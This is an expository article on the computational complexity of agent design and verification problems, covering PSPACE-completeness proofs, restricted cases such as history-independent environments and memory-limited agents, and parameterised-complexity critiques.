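# The computational complexity of designing and verifying agents

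## Stating the problem: environment, agent and task

Agent design problems belong to computational complexity theory, which studies how the time and memory needed to solve a problem grow with the size of its description. An agent, such as a program, a robot or a player in a game, chooses actions one at a time to carry out a task, and its environment responds to each action, perhaps unpredictably. In *The Computational Complexity of Agent Design Problems* (2000), Michael Wooldridge asked how hard it is to decide, from a description of the environment and the task, whether any agent can carry out the task. He found that the problem is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. Over the next few years, Wooldridge, Paul Dunne and Michael Laurence extended the analysis to other environments and tasks, and to agents with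 limited memory. In 2003, Iain Stewart corrected the definitions and sharpened the results in *The complexity of achievement and maintenance problems in agent-based systems*.

This work studies two problems. The agent design problem is to decide whether, for a given environment and task, there is an agent that succeeds whatever the environment does. The agent verification problem is to decide whether a particular agent succeeds whatever the environment does. Laurence, Dunne and Wooldridge (2003) point out in *On the Computational Complexity of Designing Bounded Agents* that even when a successful agent exists, it may need an exponentially long program, so nobody could build it.

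### The model

An environment has four parts, Env = (E, e0, A, τ): a finite set E of states, a starting state e0 in E, a finite set A of actions, and a transition rule τ. Agent and environment take turns, and a run is the record of their moves,

r = e0 a1 e1 a2 e2 … an en,

whose length n is the number of actions. The transition rule takes a run and an action and returns the set of possible next states, τ(r, a) ⊆ E. If that set has several members, the environment may move to any of them; the basic model attaches no probabilities. If the set is empty, the run ends there.

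An agent is a function Ag that maps each run so far to one action. The choice of agent determines which runs can occur. The starting state e0 alone is a run that can occur. If r can occur, Ag(r) = a, and e belongs to τ(r, a), then r followed by a and e can also occur. A run is full if it cannot be extended, either because it has reached a limit on its length or because the chosen action has no next state.

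Game theorists would call Ag a strategy, and Stewart interprets the set-up as a game in which the environment tries to make it as hard as possible for the agent to succeed. The environment need not be hostile, but the mathematics is the same, because an agent that must succeed on every run must also succeed on the runs a hostile opponent would pick.

Wooldridge's paper singled out two kinds of task. An achievement task comes with a set G of goal states, and every run must reach at least one of them. A maintenance task comes with a set B of bad states, and no run may reach any of them. Stewart's illustrations are an Internet search, which should quickly register whether it has found the data, and a web crawler that should never get at data for which it has no clearance. In symbols, with r ranging over the full runs of Ag in Env, the two design problems ask whether

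- achievement: ∃Ag ∀r ∃g ∈ G such that g occurs in r;
- maintenance: ∃Ag ∀r ∀s ∈ B, s does not occur in r.

In verification, the agent is part of the input, so the opening "∃Ag" is not needed. Most of the difficulty of the design problem comes from its two opening quantifiers, "there is an agent such that for every run".

### What the modeller decides

An environment is deterministic if each action has at most one possible next state. An agent then produces a single run, so the qualifier "for every run" is redundant.

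An environment is history-dependent if the next state may depend on the whole run and not only on the current state and action. Laurence and colleagues give a small example in which the agent may not perform the same action twice, so the actions available in a state depend on how the agent got there. Without history dependence, the environment is a directed graph with states as points and actions as labels on the arrows. In principle, any history-dependent environment can be converted to this form by including the history in the state. But the description lists the members of E one by one, and a separate state for each possible past can make that list exponentially long.

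The next choice is whether to limit the length of runs. A bounded environment comes with a number b, and no run may contain more than b actions. Stewart defines the size of the input as |E| + |A| + |τ| + b, counting b itself rather than the number of its digits, so a run is never much longer than the description of the problem. Laurence and colleagues set the limit at the number of state–action pairs, |E × A|. Wooldridge's original paper required runs of length "polynomial in the size of" |A| × |E|, which Stewart objects makes no sense. The objection is sound, because a single environment has a fixed size, and any finite length is within some polynomial of it. Stewart finds that the original proofs still essentially hold under the changed definition.

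Leaving out the bound altogether is worse, because it makes maintenance "in perpetuity", which is what we want for the web crawler, undecidable in history-dependent environments. Stewart hints at the reason. For any computer program M, we can define τ so that, given a run of length n, it simulates M for n steps and returns a bad state if M has halted by then and a harmless state otherwise. An agent can then avoid the bad state forever exactly when M never halts, which no algorithm can decide for every M.

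All of this depends on τ being given as a short program rather than a table. With ten states, five actions and b = 20, there are 50²⁰ possible runs of full length, roughly 10³⁴, while a program that computes the next states might fill a page. Complexity theory measures effort relative to the length of the input. If the input were the table, an algorithm could solve the design problem in time polynomial in the table's length by working backwards from the ends of the runs. The problem would then count as easy, even though nobody could store the table. The hardness results concern environments with short descriptions and very many possible histories.

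The program for τ must run in polynomial time, but by Rice's theorem no algorithm can tell in general whether a program does. Stewart therefore supplies a time limit with the program. The problem's input contains a pair (M, k), and on an input of length n the machine M must stop after nᵏ + k steps, rejecting if it has not finished. Laurence and colleagues use a program that takes a run, an action and a candidate next state and outputs yes or no, with running out of time counting as no. Calling it once for each state recovers the whole set of possible next states, so the two formats are interchangeable.

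### The complexity classes

The theorems place each version of the problem in a complexity class, a set of problems that computers can solve within some resource limit. Below, "polynomial" means bounded by a fixed power of the input's length.

| Class | Problems in it |
|---|---|
| NL | A program that may guess can solve them with only a logarithmic amount of memory. Example: does a path lead from one point of a directed graph to another? |
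| P | A program can solve them in polynomial time. |
| NP | Every yes answer has a short certificate that a program can check in polynomial time. Example: can some assignment of true and false satisfy this formula? |
| co-NP | Every no answer has such a certificate. Example: is this formula true under all assignments? |
| Second level of the polynomial hierarchy (Σ₂ᵖ) | They have the form "is there an x such that for every y …", where x and y are short and the rest is checkable in polynomial time. |
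| PSPACE | A program can solve them with polynomial memory, however long it takes. |
| EXPSPACE | A program can solve them with exponential memory. |
| Undecidable (not a resource class) | No program answers correctly on every input, whatever its time and memory. |

A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class can be translated into it with few computational resources; Stewart's translations need only logarithmic memory. A fast algorithm for one NP-complete problem would thus give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. Stewart also refers to NEXPSPACE, the version of EXPSPACE for programs that may guess. By Savitch's theorem, guessing can be eliminated by using roughly the square of the memory. The square of an exponential bound is still exponential, so the two classes are the same.

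Each class from NL to EXPSPACE contains the ones above it in the table, except that neither NP nor co-NP is known to contain the other. Theorists believe but have not proved that most of these containments are strict. They have proved that PSPACE is strictly smaller than EXPSPACE, because exponentially more memory makes more problems solvable. An EXPSPACE-complete problem therefore has no polynomial-time algorithm. The same claim about NP-complete problems assumes P ≠ NP. For PSPACE-complete problems it assumes P ≠ PSPACE, which is a safer assumption because it follows from P ≠ NP and could hold even if P = NP.

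P versus NP was still open on 24 November 2026, when the theorist Lance Fortnow discussed Anthropic's new proof of a related conjecture in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. The conjecture concerns algebraic circuits, which compute polynomials by adding and multiplying. Fortnow explains that algebraic circuits could be much weaker than ordinary ones, so the result does not separate any of the traditional complexity classes. He judges that settling P versus NP remains far out of reach.

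Another result of autumn 2026 does change how one should read "NP-complete". Researchers used to rely on the exponential-time hypothesis, which states that 3-SAT (satisfiability for formulas built from clauses of three variables or their negations) takes time at least 2^(cn) for n variables and some constant c > 0. In October OpenAI released a proof, with a computer-checked version, that the hypothesis is false. Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) describes the new algorithm as faster than 2^(cn) for every c > 0 but still far slower than polynomial, and reports no new result for other NP problems such as the travelling salesman. An NP-completeness theorem therefore rules out a polynomial-time algorithm if P ≠ NP, but does not by itself imply an exponential running time.

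These are also statements about the worst case. Stewart notes that satisfiability solvers handle fairly large instances in practice, and suggests that PSPACE-complete problems are "exponentially harder" and beyond the reach of such methods. This is reasonable to expect, but nobody has proved that PSPACE is harder than NP at all.

### A running example

A small environment will serve to make the later theorems concrete. Its states are e0, t, f, w, win and lose, its actions are T, F and go, and b = 3. Three variables, x1, x2 and x3, take the values true or false in the course of a run:

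1. At e0 the agent plays T or F, which sets x1.
2. The environment moves to t or to f as it pleases, which sets x2.
3. The agent plays go, and the environment moves to w.
4. At w the agent plays T or F, which sets x3.
5. The run ends in win if (x1 or x2) is true and x3 differs from x2. Otherwise it ends in lose.

One possible run is e0 T t go w F win. If the agent sticks to the moves listed, there are eight full runs:

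| x1 (agent) | x2 (environment) | x3 (agent) | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | lose |
| true | true | false | win |
| true | false | true | win |
| true | false | false | lose |
| false | true | true | lose |
| false | true | false | win |
| false | false | true | lose |
| false | false | false | lose |

There are also eight ways for an agent to behave, but they do not correspond one to one with the rows. An agent picks a value of x1 (two options), then a value of x3 for each of the environment's two possible answers (2 × 2 options). Each agent has two full runs, one per answer, and succeeds only if both end well.

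The environment is non-deterministic only after the first action. It is history-dependent at w, because the outcome depends on both x1 and x2 but w records neither. Using two copies each of t and f to record x1, and four copies of w to record x1 and x2, would remove this dependence here. With n variables to remember, however, w alone would need 2ⁿ copies. Even in this small example, a complete table for τ would have 1,029 entries, one for each of three actions after each of the 343 conceivable runs of at most two actions. The program only has to check the last state and, at w, look up two earlier moves.

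### Avoiding failure by stopping

The example can be treated as an achievement task with G = {win} or as a maintenance task with B = {lose}. Every run in the table ends in one of these two states, so the two tasks appear to require the same thing.

The achievement and maintenance tasks can have different outcomes when the agent makes a move that the rules do not provide for. Suppose the agent plays go at e0, where it is not allowed. The natural way to encode this is to let τ return the empty set, so the run ends at e0. The agent has then failed the achievement task, because it never reached win, but succeeded at the maintenance task, because it never reached lose. An agent can therefore meet the maintenance specification by making an illegal move at once, and the answer to the design question is yes for a reason unrelated to x1, x2 or x3.

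Published definitions can also make a task trivial by accident. Stewart lets an agent halt the run at any time by returning a special symbol, ε. Read literally, this means an agent can solve any maintenance task by halting immediately, provided the starting state is not already bad. Stewart can hardly have meant this, since the same paper classifies most maintenance problems as intractable. The paper also counts a dead end as success, since its procedure for maintenance with two states accepts as soon as it finds an action with no next state.

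Laurence and colleagues close both gaps. First, their agents must name an action for as long as the environment permits one. Second, when carrying a hardness proof over from achievement to maintenance, they note that an agent "could simply associate a disallowed action with each state", so they change τ to make such actions lead to the bad state. Both repairs are necessary, because an agent that cannot make illegal moves can still stop if it is allowed to. In the running example, the second repair sets τ(e0, go) = {lose}, and does the same for T or F at t and f and for go at w. From here on, the example includes both repairs, which make the two tasks coincide.

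Elsewhere in the same paper, Laurence and colleagues add a "dead state" that every missing move leads to and that has no way out. The modeller must then decide explicitly whether to list that state as bad. Sometimes it should not be, because a crawler that has switched itself off reads no forbidden data, and its owner may be content with that. An owner who also wants some crawling done must set the agent the task of reaching a goal state while avoiding every bad one on the way.

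## Deciding whether any agent can do the task

A program can settle the agent design problem by looking ahead through the possible runs, much as a chess program looks ahead through moves. For an achievement task in a bounded environment, call a run winning if it already contains a goal state, or if some action leads only to winning runs. A successful agent exists exactly when the starting run e0 is winning. As a program, the test is:

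```
wins(r):
    if r contains a goal state, answer yes
    if r has b actions, answer no
    for each action a in A:
        if τ(r, a) is not empty
           and wins(r a e) is yes for every e in τ(r, a),
           answer yes
    answer no
```

If the answer for e0 is yes, an agent that takes the actions that made the runs winning will succeed. If it is no, every action either ends the run or allows a response that leaves the run not winning. The environment can keep giving such responses until the run ends, so every agent can fail.

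The program needs only small changes to handle maintenance. It returns no for a run that contains a bad state and yes for a run that reaches b actions without one. The test for an empty set must be removed, because a run that ends early without a bad state is a success.

The search needs little memory but a lot of time. With two actions and two possible responses, each round multiplies the number of runs by four, so 50 rounds give 4⁵⁰, or about 10³⁰, full runs. A computer that checked a billion of them per second would need about 40 trillion years. But the search stores only one run of 100 binary choices at a time, plus a record of the options it hasn't yet tried in each round. After each run, it erases the last move and tries the next option. The program for τ also needs memory, but it runs in polynomial time, so it can use only a polynomial amount. The design problem is therefore in PSPACE.

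Stewart uses a variant of this search that guesses the agent's action at each point and never revises a guess, then applies Savitch's theorem to remove the guessing. Trying every action in turn gives the same result without the theorem. The variant shows how much of the work comes from the environment. Even a program that always guessed right would have to check both of the environment's responses in each of the 50 rounds. That makes 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) runs, which would take the same computer 13 days.

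### The search on the running example

The search first tries T at e0, which makes x1 true. If the environment moves to t, the agent plays go and arrives at w, where T loses because x3 would equal x2, but F wins. If the environment moves to f instead, T wins at w. The agent can win after either response, so the search can stop and answer yes. It has checked three of the eight full runs in the table, not counting disallowed moves, which all lead straight to lose.

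If the search had tried F at e0 first, it would have found that the response f makes (x1 or x2) false, and that the agent then loses whatever it does. So the only one of the eight possible behaviours that succeeds is to make x1 true and give x3 the opposite value to x2.

### Why the problem is PSPACE-hard

To prove that the design problem is among the hardest in PSPACE, we have to show how to turn any other problem in the class into an environment. The running example already contains the main idea. Asking whether it has a successful agent is the same as asking whether this formula is true:

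∃x1 ∀x2 ∃x3 ((x1 or x2) and x3 ≠ x2)

The agent sets the variables that follow "there exists", and the environment sets those that follow "for all". AIhub's *practical complexity of optimal play in games for two* (2022) describes quantified formulas in general as games like this, in which two players set the variables in the order of the quantifiers. The formula is true if the player who sets the "there exists" variables has a winning strategy.

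The same construction turns any such formula into an environment. Each "there exists" variable gets a state in which the agent plays T or F, and each "for all" variable gets a pair of states between which the environment chooses. After the last choice, the program for τ reads the variables' values from the run and evaluates the formula. The number of states, the bound b and the length of the program are all roughly proportional to the length of the formula. Deciding whether quantified formulas are true is a standard PSPACE-complete problem, so agent design is PSPACE-hard.

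A game with few rounds can represent every computation that uses little memory, even though a program with m bits of memory can run for 2ᵐ steps without repeating itself. Suppose the agent claims that the program gets from memory contents C to memory contents D in 2ᵐ steps. The agent must name the contents halfway through, and the environment picks one of the two halves for the agent to defend next. After m rounds, the claim concerns a single step, which is easy to check. If the original claim is true, the agent can win by naming the correct contents each time. If it is false, at least one half is false whatever the agent names, so the environment can win by always picking a false half. Fifty rounds are enough to settle a claim about 10¹⁵ steps. Naming the halfway contents takes m moves, one per bit, so the whole game lasts about m² moves.

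Stewart's proof leaves out the formulas and starts from alternating Turing machines, idealised computers whose steps can offer a choice of either of two types. At an existential step the machine accepts if at least one option leads to acceptance, and at a universal step only if all of them do. By the halving argument, machines of this type can solve every problem in PSPACE in polynomial time. The proof then goes as follows:

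1. Add dummy steps to the machine so that existential and universal steps alternate, starting with an existential one, and no step has more than two options.
2. Give the agent two actions, l and r, with which it takes the left or right option at existential steps.
3. Give the environment three states. Two of them, ql and qr, record which option the environment took at a universal step. The third, qa, means that the machine has accepted, and is the only goal state.
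4. Let the program for τ replay the machine's computation, following the choices recorded in the run, and return the states that match the next options. This takes time proportional to the length of the run.
5. Set b to the running time of the machine.

An agent that always reaches qa exists exactly when the machine accepts its input. The environment has three states however complex the machine is, so the difficulty comes entirely from the program for τ and the number of possible histories. For maintenance tasks, Stewart instead uses qa to mark rejection and makes it a bad state. Missing options must then also lead to the bad state, as in the running example.

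Stewart wrote this proof partly to repair the one in *The Computational Complexity of Agent Design Problems*. Besides including a meaningless condition on the length of runs, that paper had, in Stewart's words, "completely overlooked" how the translation represents τ. The proof works only if the translation is easy to compute, but its output must include τ, which would be exponentially long if written as a table. Stewart instead uses one fixed simulator that can replay any alternating machine on any input. The translation copies out the simulator with the machine and its input inserted, which needs only logarithmic memory. Wooldridge's theorem still holds after both corrections, and the design problem is PSPACE-complete for both achievement and maintenance.

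Two-player games are often PSPACE-complete for the same reason. In a Maker-Maker game, the players take turns claiming points, and the first to claim every point of some listed set wins, as in noughts and crosses. The problem is to decide whether the first player wins or draws with optimal play. Theorists already knew this to be PSPACE-complete when each set has six points, and Galliot and Sénizergues (2025), in *Maker-Maker games of rank 4 are PSPACE-complete*, prove it for sets of at most four. Players in these games need to know only the current position, but a board of n points has up to 3ⁿ positions. Stewart's environment has almost no positions but a vast number of histories, which affects a search in much the same way.

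### What a yes answer provides

We can know that a successful agent exists without having one. An agent stored as a table can easily reach the exponential length that Laurence and colleagues warn of. With two possible responses per round and 50 rounds, the table would need an action for each of about 10¹⁵ situations.

A short program always exists, however, because the agent can run the search before each move and play an action that the search finds to be winning. This agent needs little memory, but in the 50-round example its first move might take trillions of years. The difficulty is finding a program that is both short and fast. If every solvable environment had one, the design problem would amount to deciding whether some short, fast program succeeds on every run, which would place it at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. All of PSPACE would then lie at that level too, which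 theorists consider very unlikely. So there are probably environments where success is possible but no short, fast program can achieve it.

### Deterministic environments and plans

In a deterministic environment, an agent can predict the result of each action, so it amounts to a list of at most b actions. This list is an NP certificate, because one can check it by applying τ at most b times and looking for a goal state. Laurence and colleagues prove NP-hardness by a reduction from satisfiability. Their environment has a state for each variable x1, …, xn, where the agent chooses true or false for that variable. The last action leads to the goal state if the chosen values make the formula true, and to a losing state otherwise. Their theorem concerns agents that see only the current state, but memory would not help here because a run visits each variable's state only once. Bounded design is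 therefore NP-complete in deterministic environments.

The problem is equally easy if only at least one possible run has to succeed. Leuştean (2024), in *Logic for Multiagent Systems*, a course based on Wooldridge's textbook, calls this the "optimistic" definition of success, in contrast to the usual "pessimistic" one, which requires every run to succeed. A single successful run is then a certificate, and Stewart's constructions confirm that the optimistic problem is NP-complete even when the environment is non-deterministic.

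Planning researchers call a fixed list of actions a plan. In the running example, no plan works, because (T, go, T) loses if the environment moves to t, and (T, go, F) loses if it moves to f. The successful agent makes its last choice after seeing what the environment did. This corresponds to the order of the quantifiers in the formula. If ∃x3 came before ∀x2, the formula would be false, because no fixed value of x3 differs from both true and false.

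Bylander (1994) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* that planning can be PSPACE-complete even without uncertainty. STRIPS is a 1971 notation for planning problems. A state is a set of conditions that hold, such as "the door is open". An operator, or action, has preconditions that must hold before the agent can apply it and postconditions that it makes true or false. The planner knows the starting state, and every operator has a single predictable effect. But 50 conditions give 2⁵⁰ possible states, and even the shortest plan may be exponentially long, so a plan no longer serves as a short certificate.

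Bylander's algorithm saves memory by repeatedly halving the plan, as in the hardness proof above. To find out whether a plan of at most N steps leads from one state to another, it tries every state as a halfway point and checks the two halves separately. It keeps only about log N states in memory. If operators can make conditions true but never false, no plan needs more steps than there are conditions, and the problem is only NP-complete. This supports the view that STRIPS planning is hard because plans can be long. In agent design, the runs are short, and the problem is hard because the environment can respond in different ways.

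Bylander's PSPACE-completeness result holds even when each operator has only two preconditions and two postconditions. With one of each, planning is NP-hard, but its exact complexity was still unknown when Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues studied it in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS^1_1* (February 2026). Bylander also points out that the hardness doesn't depend on whether the planner is deliberative, reactive or case-based. The same is true of agent design, because hardness theorems apply to any algorithm that answers correctly on every input.

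### Longer runs

STRIPS planning stays within PSPACE even when plans are long, because only the current state matters and a state takes up little memory. In a history-dependent environment the whole run can matter, so long runs make the problem harder. As a compromise for maintenance tasks, Stewart studies finite runs of up to 2ᵇ actions and suggests that this may be long enough in practice. With b = 50 and one action per millisecond, the longest run would last about 36,000 years.

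The search still gives the right answer for such runs, but it now needs exponential memory to store up to 2ᵇ actions. The hardness proof also still works if the alternating machines run for exponential time instead of polynomial time. Both design problems are therefore EXPSPACE-complete (NEXPSPACE-complete in Stewart's notation), so no algorithm can solve them with polynomial memory, let alone in polynomial time.

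### No limit on runs

Without a limit, both tasks are undecidable in history-dependent environments, but they differ in which answers a program can confirm. For achievement, if some agent is certain to reach a goal state eventually, then there is a number N such that every run of this agent reaches a goal within N actions. This holds because each action has finitely many possible responses. If there were no such N, the agent would have runs of every length without reaching a goal. We could then build an infinite run that never reaches a goal by always choosing a response after which the run can continue arbitrarily long without reaching one.

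A program can therefore run the bounded search with b = 1, then b = 2, and so on. If a successful agent exists, the program will find one when b reaches N. If none exists, the program runs forever without ever establishing that. A problem is recursively enumerable if some program confirms every yes answer in this way, even if it may never stop when the answer is no.

For maintenance the situation is reversed, and a program can confirm every no but not every yes. If no agent can stay out of the bad states for ever, then by a similar argument about finitely many choices, there is some N for which no agent can stay out of them for even N actions. The repeated search will eventually reach this N and confirm the no. If another program could confirm every yes, we could run the two side by side until one answered. This would decide the halting problem, because the environment that simulates a program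 M encodes that problem as a maintenance task. Unbounded maintenance is therefore not recursively enumerable. For the web crawler, a long enough search will show that a breach is unavoidable if it is, but no general method can confirm every case in which the crawler can stay clear of forbidden data for good. A proof written for one particular environment may still confirm it there.

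## Restricting the problem until it can be solved

A designer who cannot solve the general problem can look for easier special cases that are still useful. The obvious restrictions are a smaller environment, an environment without history dependence, an agent with little memory and a less demanding task.

### Fewer states and actions

Limiting the size of the environment hardly makes bounded design easier. Stewart determined the problem's complexity for every number of states and actions. The hardness proof in the last section needs only three states and two actions, so the problem is PSPACE-complete for environments at least that large.

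With two states and at least two actions, the problem is NP-complete. The environment starts in one state, q, and the other state is the goal. Until a run reaches the goal, it stays in q, so the agent has nothing to react to and might as well follow a fixed list of b actions. To check a list, we apply τ to one action after another, assuming that the environment stays in q whenever it can. The list succeeds if at some point the goal is the only possible next state. A combination lock is an example, since it gives no feedback until it opens.

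With one action and at least three states, the agent has no choices, so the question is whether every run reaches the goal. A single run that never reaches the goal is a short certificate that the answer is no, and the problem is co-NP-complete. With one action and two states, we only need to follow one run, the one that stays in q as long as possible. The problem is then P-complete, because τ can be any polynomial-time program and we have to run it. With one state, the problem is trivial.

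Maintenance tasks have the same classification. Stewart finds that if runs can have up to 2ᵇ actions, each class is replaced by its exponential counterpart. Even with two states and one action, the problem is then complete for exponential time, so it provably has no polynomial-time algorithm.

### Removing history dependence

Removing history dependence helps far more. A table for τ then needs just one entry per state–action pair, and we can work backwards from the goal:

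1. Mark every goal state.
2. Mark any state that has an action whose possible next states are all marked (there must be at least one).
3. Repeat step 2 until a pass marks nothing new.

After i passes of step 2, the marked states are those from which the agent can guarantee reaching a goal within i actions. A successful agent therefore exists if the starting state is marked after b passes.

Adding the copies of t, f and w described earlier unfolds the running example into a history-independent environment with 11 states. Write t(T) for the copy of t where x1 is true, and w(TF) for the copy of w where x1 is true and x2 is false. After marking win, the algorithm proceeds as follows:

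- Pass 1 marks w(TT), w(TF) and w(FT), since each has an action that leads to win. It leaves out w(FF), where both values of x3 lose.
- Pass 2 marks t(T), f(T) and t(F), where go leads to a marked copy of w. It leaves out f(F), where go leads to w(FF).
- Pass 3 marks e0, because T leads to t(T) or f(T) and both have marks. F would not be enough, as the environment could respond with f(F).

The algorithm marks the starting state on the third pass and b = 3, so the answer is yes. The algorithm also produces the agent. In each marked state, the agent takes the action that led the algorithm to mark that state, so it needs no memory.

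Every pass except the last marks at least one new state, so the number of passes is at most the number of states. The algorithm therefore runs in polynomial time, and Laurence and colleagues list the history-independent problems as being in P. In deterministic environments, the problem is to find a path in a directed graph, which is NL-complete. In non-deterministic environments, it is P-complete, because evaluating a circuit of AND and OR gates is a case of it. The agent starts at the circuit's output gate and moves back towards the circuit's inputs. The agent chooses which input to follow at each OR gate, and the environment chooses at each AND gate. The agent can guarantee reaching a circuit input whose value is true exactly when the circuit's output is true.

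For maintenance, we mark the bad states, then keep marking any state in which every action can lead to a marked state, until no more qualify. The agent can avoid the bad states if the starting state is still unmarked at the end. Because the marking always finishes, this works even without a limit on the length of runs. The question about the web crawler, undecidable in general, can be answered quickly if the crawler's environment is history-independent and small enough to list.

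Unfolding states to record the history can make their number grow exponentially. If the agent and the environment each set one binary variable per round for ten rounds, the outcome may depend on all twenty variables. In that case, a few dozen states become more than 4¹⁰, or about a million. Unfolding is practical when a short summary of the past is enough. For instance, if a crawler may make at most 1,000 requests, adding a request counter multiplies the number of states by only 1,001.

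### Limiting the agent's memory

Another approach leaves the environment unrestricted and looks only for agents small enough to build. A yes answer to the general problem does not guarantee that such an agent exists. Laurence and colleagues connect their work with Stuart Russell's notion of bounded optimality, which judges an agent against what is achievable with the available memory and processing power.

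They study three kinds of agent:

- A reactive agent chooses its action from the current state alone. Its program is a table with one action per state.
- A k-reactive agent uses the last k states and the actions between them. With 100 states and 10 actions, its table has up to 100,000 entries for k = 2 and 100 million for k = 3.
- An oblivious agent uses only the number of actions taken so far. In other words, it follows a plan.

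In the original six-state example, no reactive agent succeeds, because it must always play the same action at w, but it needs F if it came from t and T if it came from f. No oblivious agent succeeds either, because no plan works. A 2-reactive agent can tell at w whether it came from t or f, so it succeeds by playing T at e0, go at t and f, and the right answer at w. So even when no agent of one kind succeeds, an agent with slightly more memory may.

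Laurence and colleagues prove that design is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy for all three kinds of agent. It belongs to that level because the problem is to decide whether there is a table that makes every run succeed, and both the table and each run are short. To prove hardness, they start from formulas of the form ∃x1 … xn ∀y1 … yn φ. The agent sets x1, the environment sets y1, the agent sets x2, and so on. An agent with full memory could make x2 depend on y1, but a reactive agent sees only that it is time to set x2, so it has to fix all its values in advance, as the formula requires.

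The value of k doesn't affect the complexity class as long as it is fixed. Treating each sequence of k states, with the actions between them, as a single state turns a k-reactive problem into a reactive one. Conversely, stretching each state into a chain of k states turns a reactive problem into a k-reactive one, because an agent that remembers k states then knows only its current state in the original problem.

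Limiting memory therefore moves the problem from PSPACE to a class that is probably smaller but still contains all of NP and co-NP. A designer could use one satisfiability solver to generate candidate tables and another to search for a run on which each candidate fails. Each failing run would then rule out every later table that fails on it. This may work well on some environments, though it can take exponentially many attempts. In deterministic environments, limiting memory does not lower the complexity, since design is NP-complete with or without the limit.

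Removing history dependence also helps much less if the agent cannot see the state. Laurence and colleagues state that it is PSPACE-hard to find an oblivious agent that reaches one state while avoiding another in a history-independent, non-deterministic environment, with no limit given on the number of actions. Such an agent has to plan for every state it might be in. With n states, there are 2ⁿ sets of possible states to track, and the shortest successful plan may be very long. The problem is still decidable because the number of sets is finite.

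### Changing the standard of success

A designer can also settle for an agent that has at least some chance of reaching its goal. *Optimistic and Disjunctive Agent Design Problems* (Wooldridge and Dunne, 2000) considers such agents. In the running example, five of the eight behaviours qualify, though only one of the five is certain to win. This is the optimistic problem from the last section, and Stewart shows that it remains NP-complete even with a single action and three states, because the task is then to find a series of responses from the environment that leads to the goal.

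A more useful standard is success with probability above some threshold p. Suppose the environment in the example moves to t or f with probability ½ each. One behaviour then wins with probability 1, four with probability ½ and three with probability 0. The optimistic problem is the case p = 0. But for any fixed p strictly between 0 and 1, the problem is PSPACE-complete again.

The search from the last section still works if it computes probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers, taking the average over the environment's responses and the maximum over the agent's actions. Accepting a small risk of failure does not make the worst case any easier. In a game with n fair random responses, every full run has probability at least 2⁻ⁿ, so an agent whose chance of success exceeds 1 − 2⁻ⁿ has no failing runs and is certain to succeed. For a lower threshold such as 90%, we can add an opening random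 move that sometimes ends the game in failure, with the odds set so that only an agent that never fails after that move exceeds 90% overall.

Other tasks combine several requirements. Wooldridge and Dunne's combined task is to reach a goal while maintaining some condition. Their disjunctive task supplies several goals, each with its own condition, and the agent must reach one of them on every run while maintaining that goal's condition. More generally, a task can be any Boolean formula whose variables record whether the run has visited certain states. Achievement is the formula x, and maintenance is "not x". Laurence and colleagues report that in history-dependent environments, the problem is as hard as plain achievement for every fixed formula that is neither always true nor always false.

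In history-independent environments, the complexity depends on whether the formula is fixed. If it is fixed and has three variables, recording which ones have become true multiplies the number of states by at most eight, so backward marking still works. But if the formula is part of the input, the problem is NP-complete even in simple deterministic environments. For example, an agent might walk down a corridor and pass through one of two doors for each variable. Its route sets all the variables, so finding a successful route means satisfying the formula. If the environment chooses some of the doors, the formula becomes quantified and the problem is PSPACE-complete. A simple environment no longer makes the problem easy because the task itself depends on the history.

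The table below lists the results for bounded environments. Each problem is complete for the class shown, and environments may be history-dependent unless the row excludes this.

| Restriction or change | Deterministic | Non-deterministic |
|---|---|---|
| None | NP | PSPACE |
| 3 or more states, 2 or more actions | NP | PSPACE |
| 2 states, 2 or more actions | NP | NP |
| 3 or more states, 1 action | P | co-NP |
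| 2 states, 1 action | P | P |
| No history dependence | NL | P |
| Reactive, k-reactive or oblivious agent | NP | Σ₂ᵖ |
| One successful run is enough | NP | NP |
| Success with probability above p (0 < p < 1) | NP | PSPACE |
| No history dependence, but a Boolean formula in the input as the task | NP | PSPACE |

### Is the model too general?

In *Exploring Options for Efficiently Evaluating the Playability of Computer Game Agents* (2015), Todd Wareham and Scott Watson doubt that results of this kind are informative. They object that models built on arbitrary Turing machines or logical formulas are so powerful that their intractability is "unsurprising". They add that these models hide nearly all the details of agents and environments, and so give little guidance on which restrictions might help.

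Stewart's proof builds a whole computer into τ, but the problem is hard even if τ is much weaker. Stewart suggested restricting τ to programs that need only logarithmic memory, and asked whether the results would still hold. The PSPACE result still holds, because the formula game from the last section can also be encoded with three states and two actions. The environment sets its variables by moving to one of two states, the third state is the goal, and evaluating the formula at the end needs only logarithmic memory.

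More concrete models are hard too, including Wareham and Watson's own, which represents characters in a computer game as finite-state machines that trade items and facts with a human player. One shopkeeper, for example, hands over a false amulet when a player with a sword threatens him. Deciding whether the player can obtain certain items and facts within t interactions is NP-hard, even with one character and no time limit. The player is like an agent in a deterministic environment, so the result agrees with the table.

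Robot design shows the same pattern. *Exploring Algorithmic Options for the Efficient Design and Reconfiguration* (Wareham, 2015) found that designing swarms of reactive robots for a known world stays intractable under a "surprisingly large number of restrictions". In *Environmental Sensing Options for Robot Teams* (2022), the task is to build a robot's controller from a library of parts. The hardness proof uses a grid that a robot can cross only if its few eastward moves encode a solution to a hard graph problem.

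Wareham and Watson look for restrictions that make the problem easy. They use parameterised complexity, the study of whether a problem becomes easy when certain numbers, the parameters, are small. The running time may grow very quickly with the parameters, but it must be polynomial in the size of the input, with an exponent that does not depend on the parameters. They consider twelve parameters and find one combination that makes the problem easy: the number of characters, the number of possible interactions per state and the number of interactions in the game. With 5 characters, 3 interactions per state and 6 interactions in the game, there are at most 15⁶, or about 11 million, sequences to try. Limiting the size of each character and the length of the game is not enough if there are many characters.

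The general model gives a similar answer. If |E|, |A| and b are all small, there are at most (|E| × |A|)ᵇ full runs to search. Under standard assumptions, all three limits are necessary. Stewart's three-state theorem shows that b must be small. |E| and |A| must also be small, because if either is large, the model can encode the problem of finding k points in a graph that are all joined to each other, which theorists believe does not become easy in this sense when k is small. With many actions, the agent can choose the k points and succeeds if they are all joined, while with many states, the environment can choose them and the agent succeeds if any two are not joined.

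The general model identifies restrictions that work, including the most useful one, removing history dependence. But it cannot distinguish a game with few characters from one with few items, because both numbers enter it only through τ. Wareham and Watson's model can, and they use it to make practical suggestions, such as splitting a long game into short ones or making only a few of the shopkeepers and wizards worth talking to.

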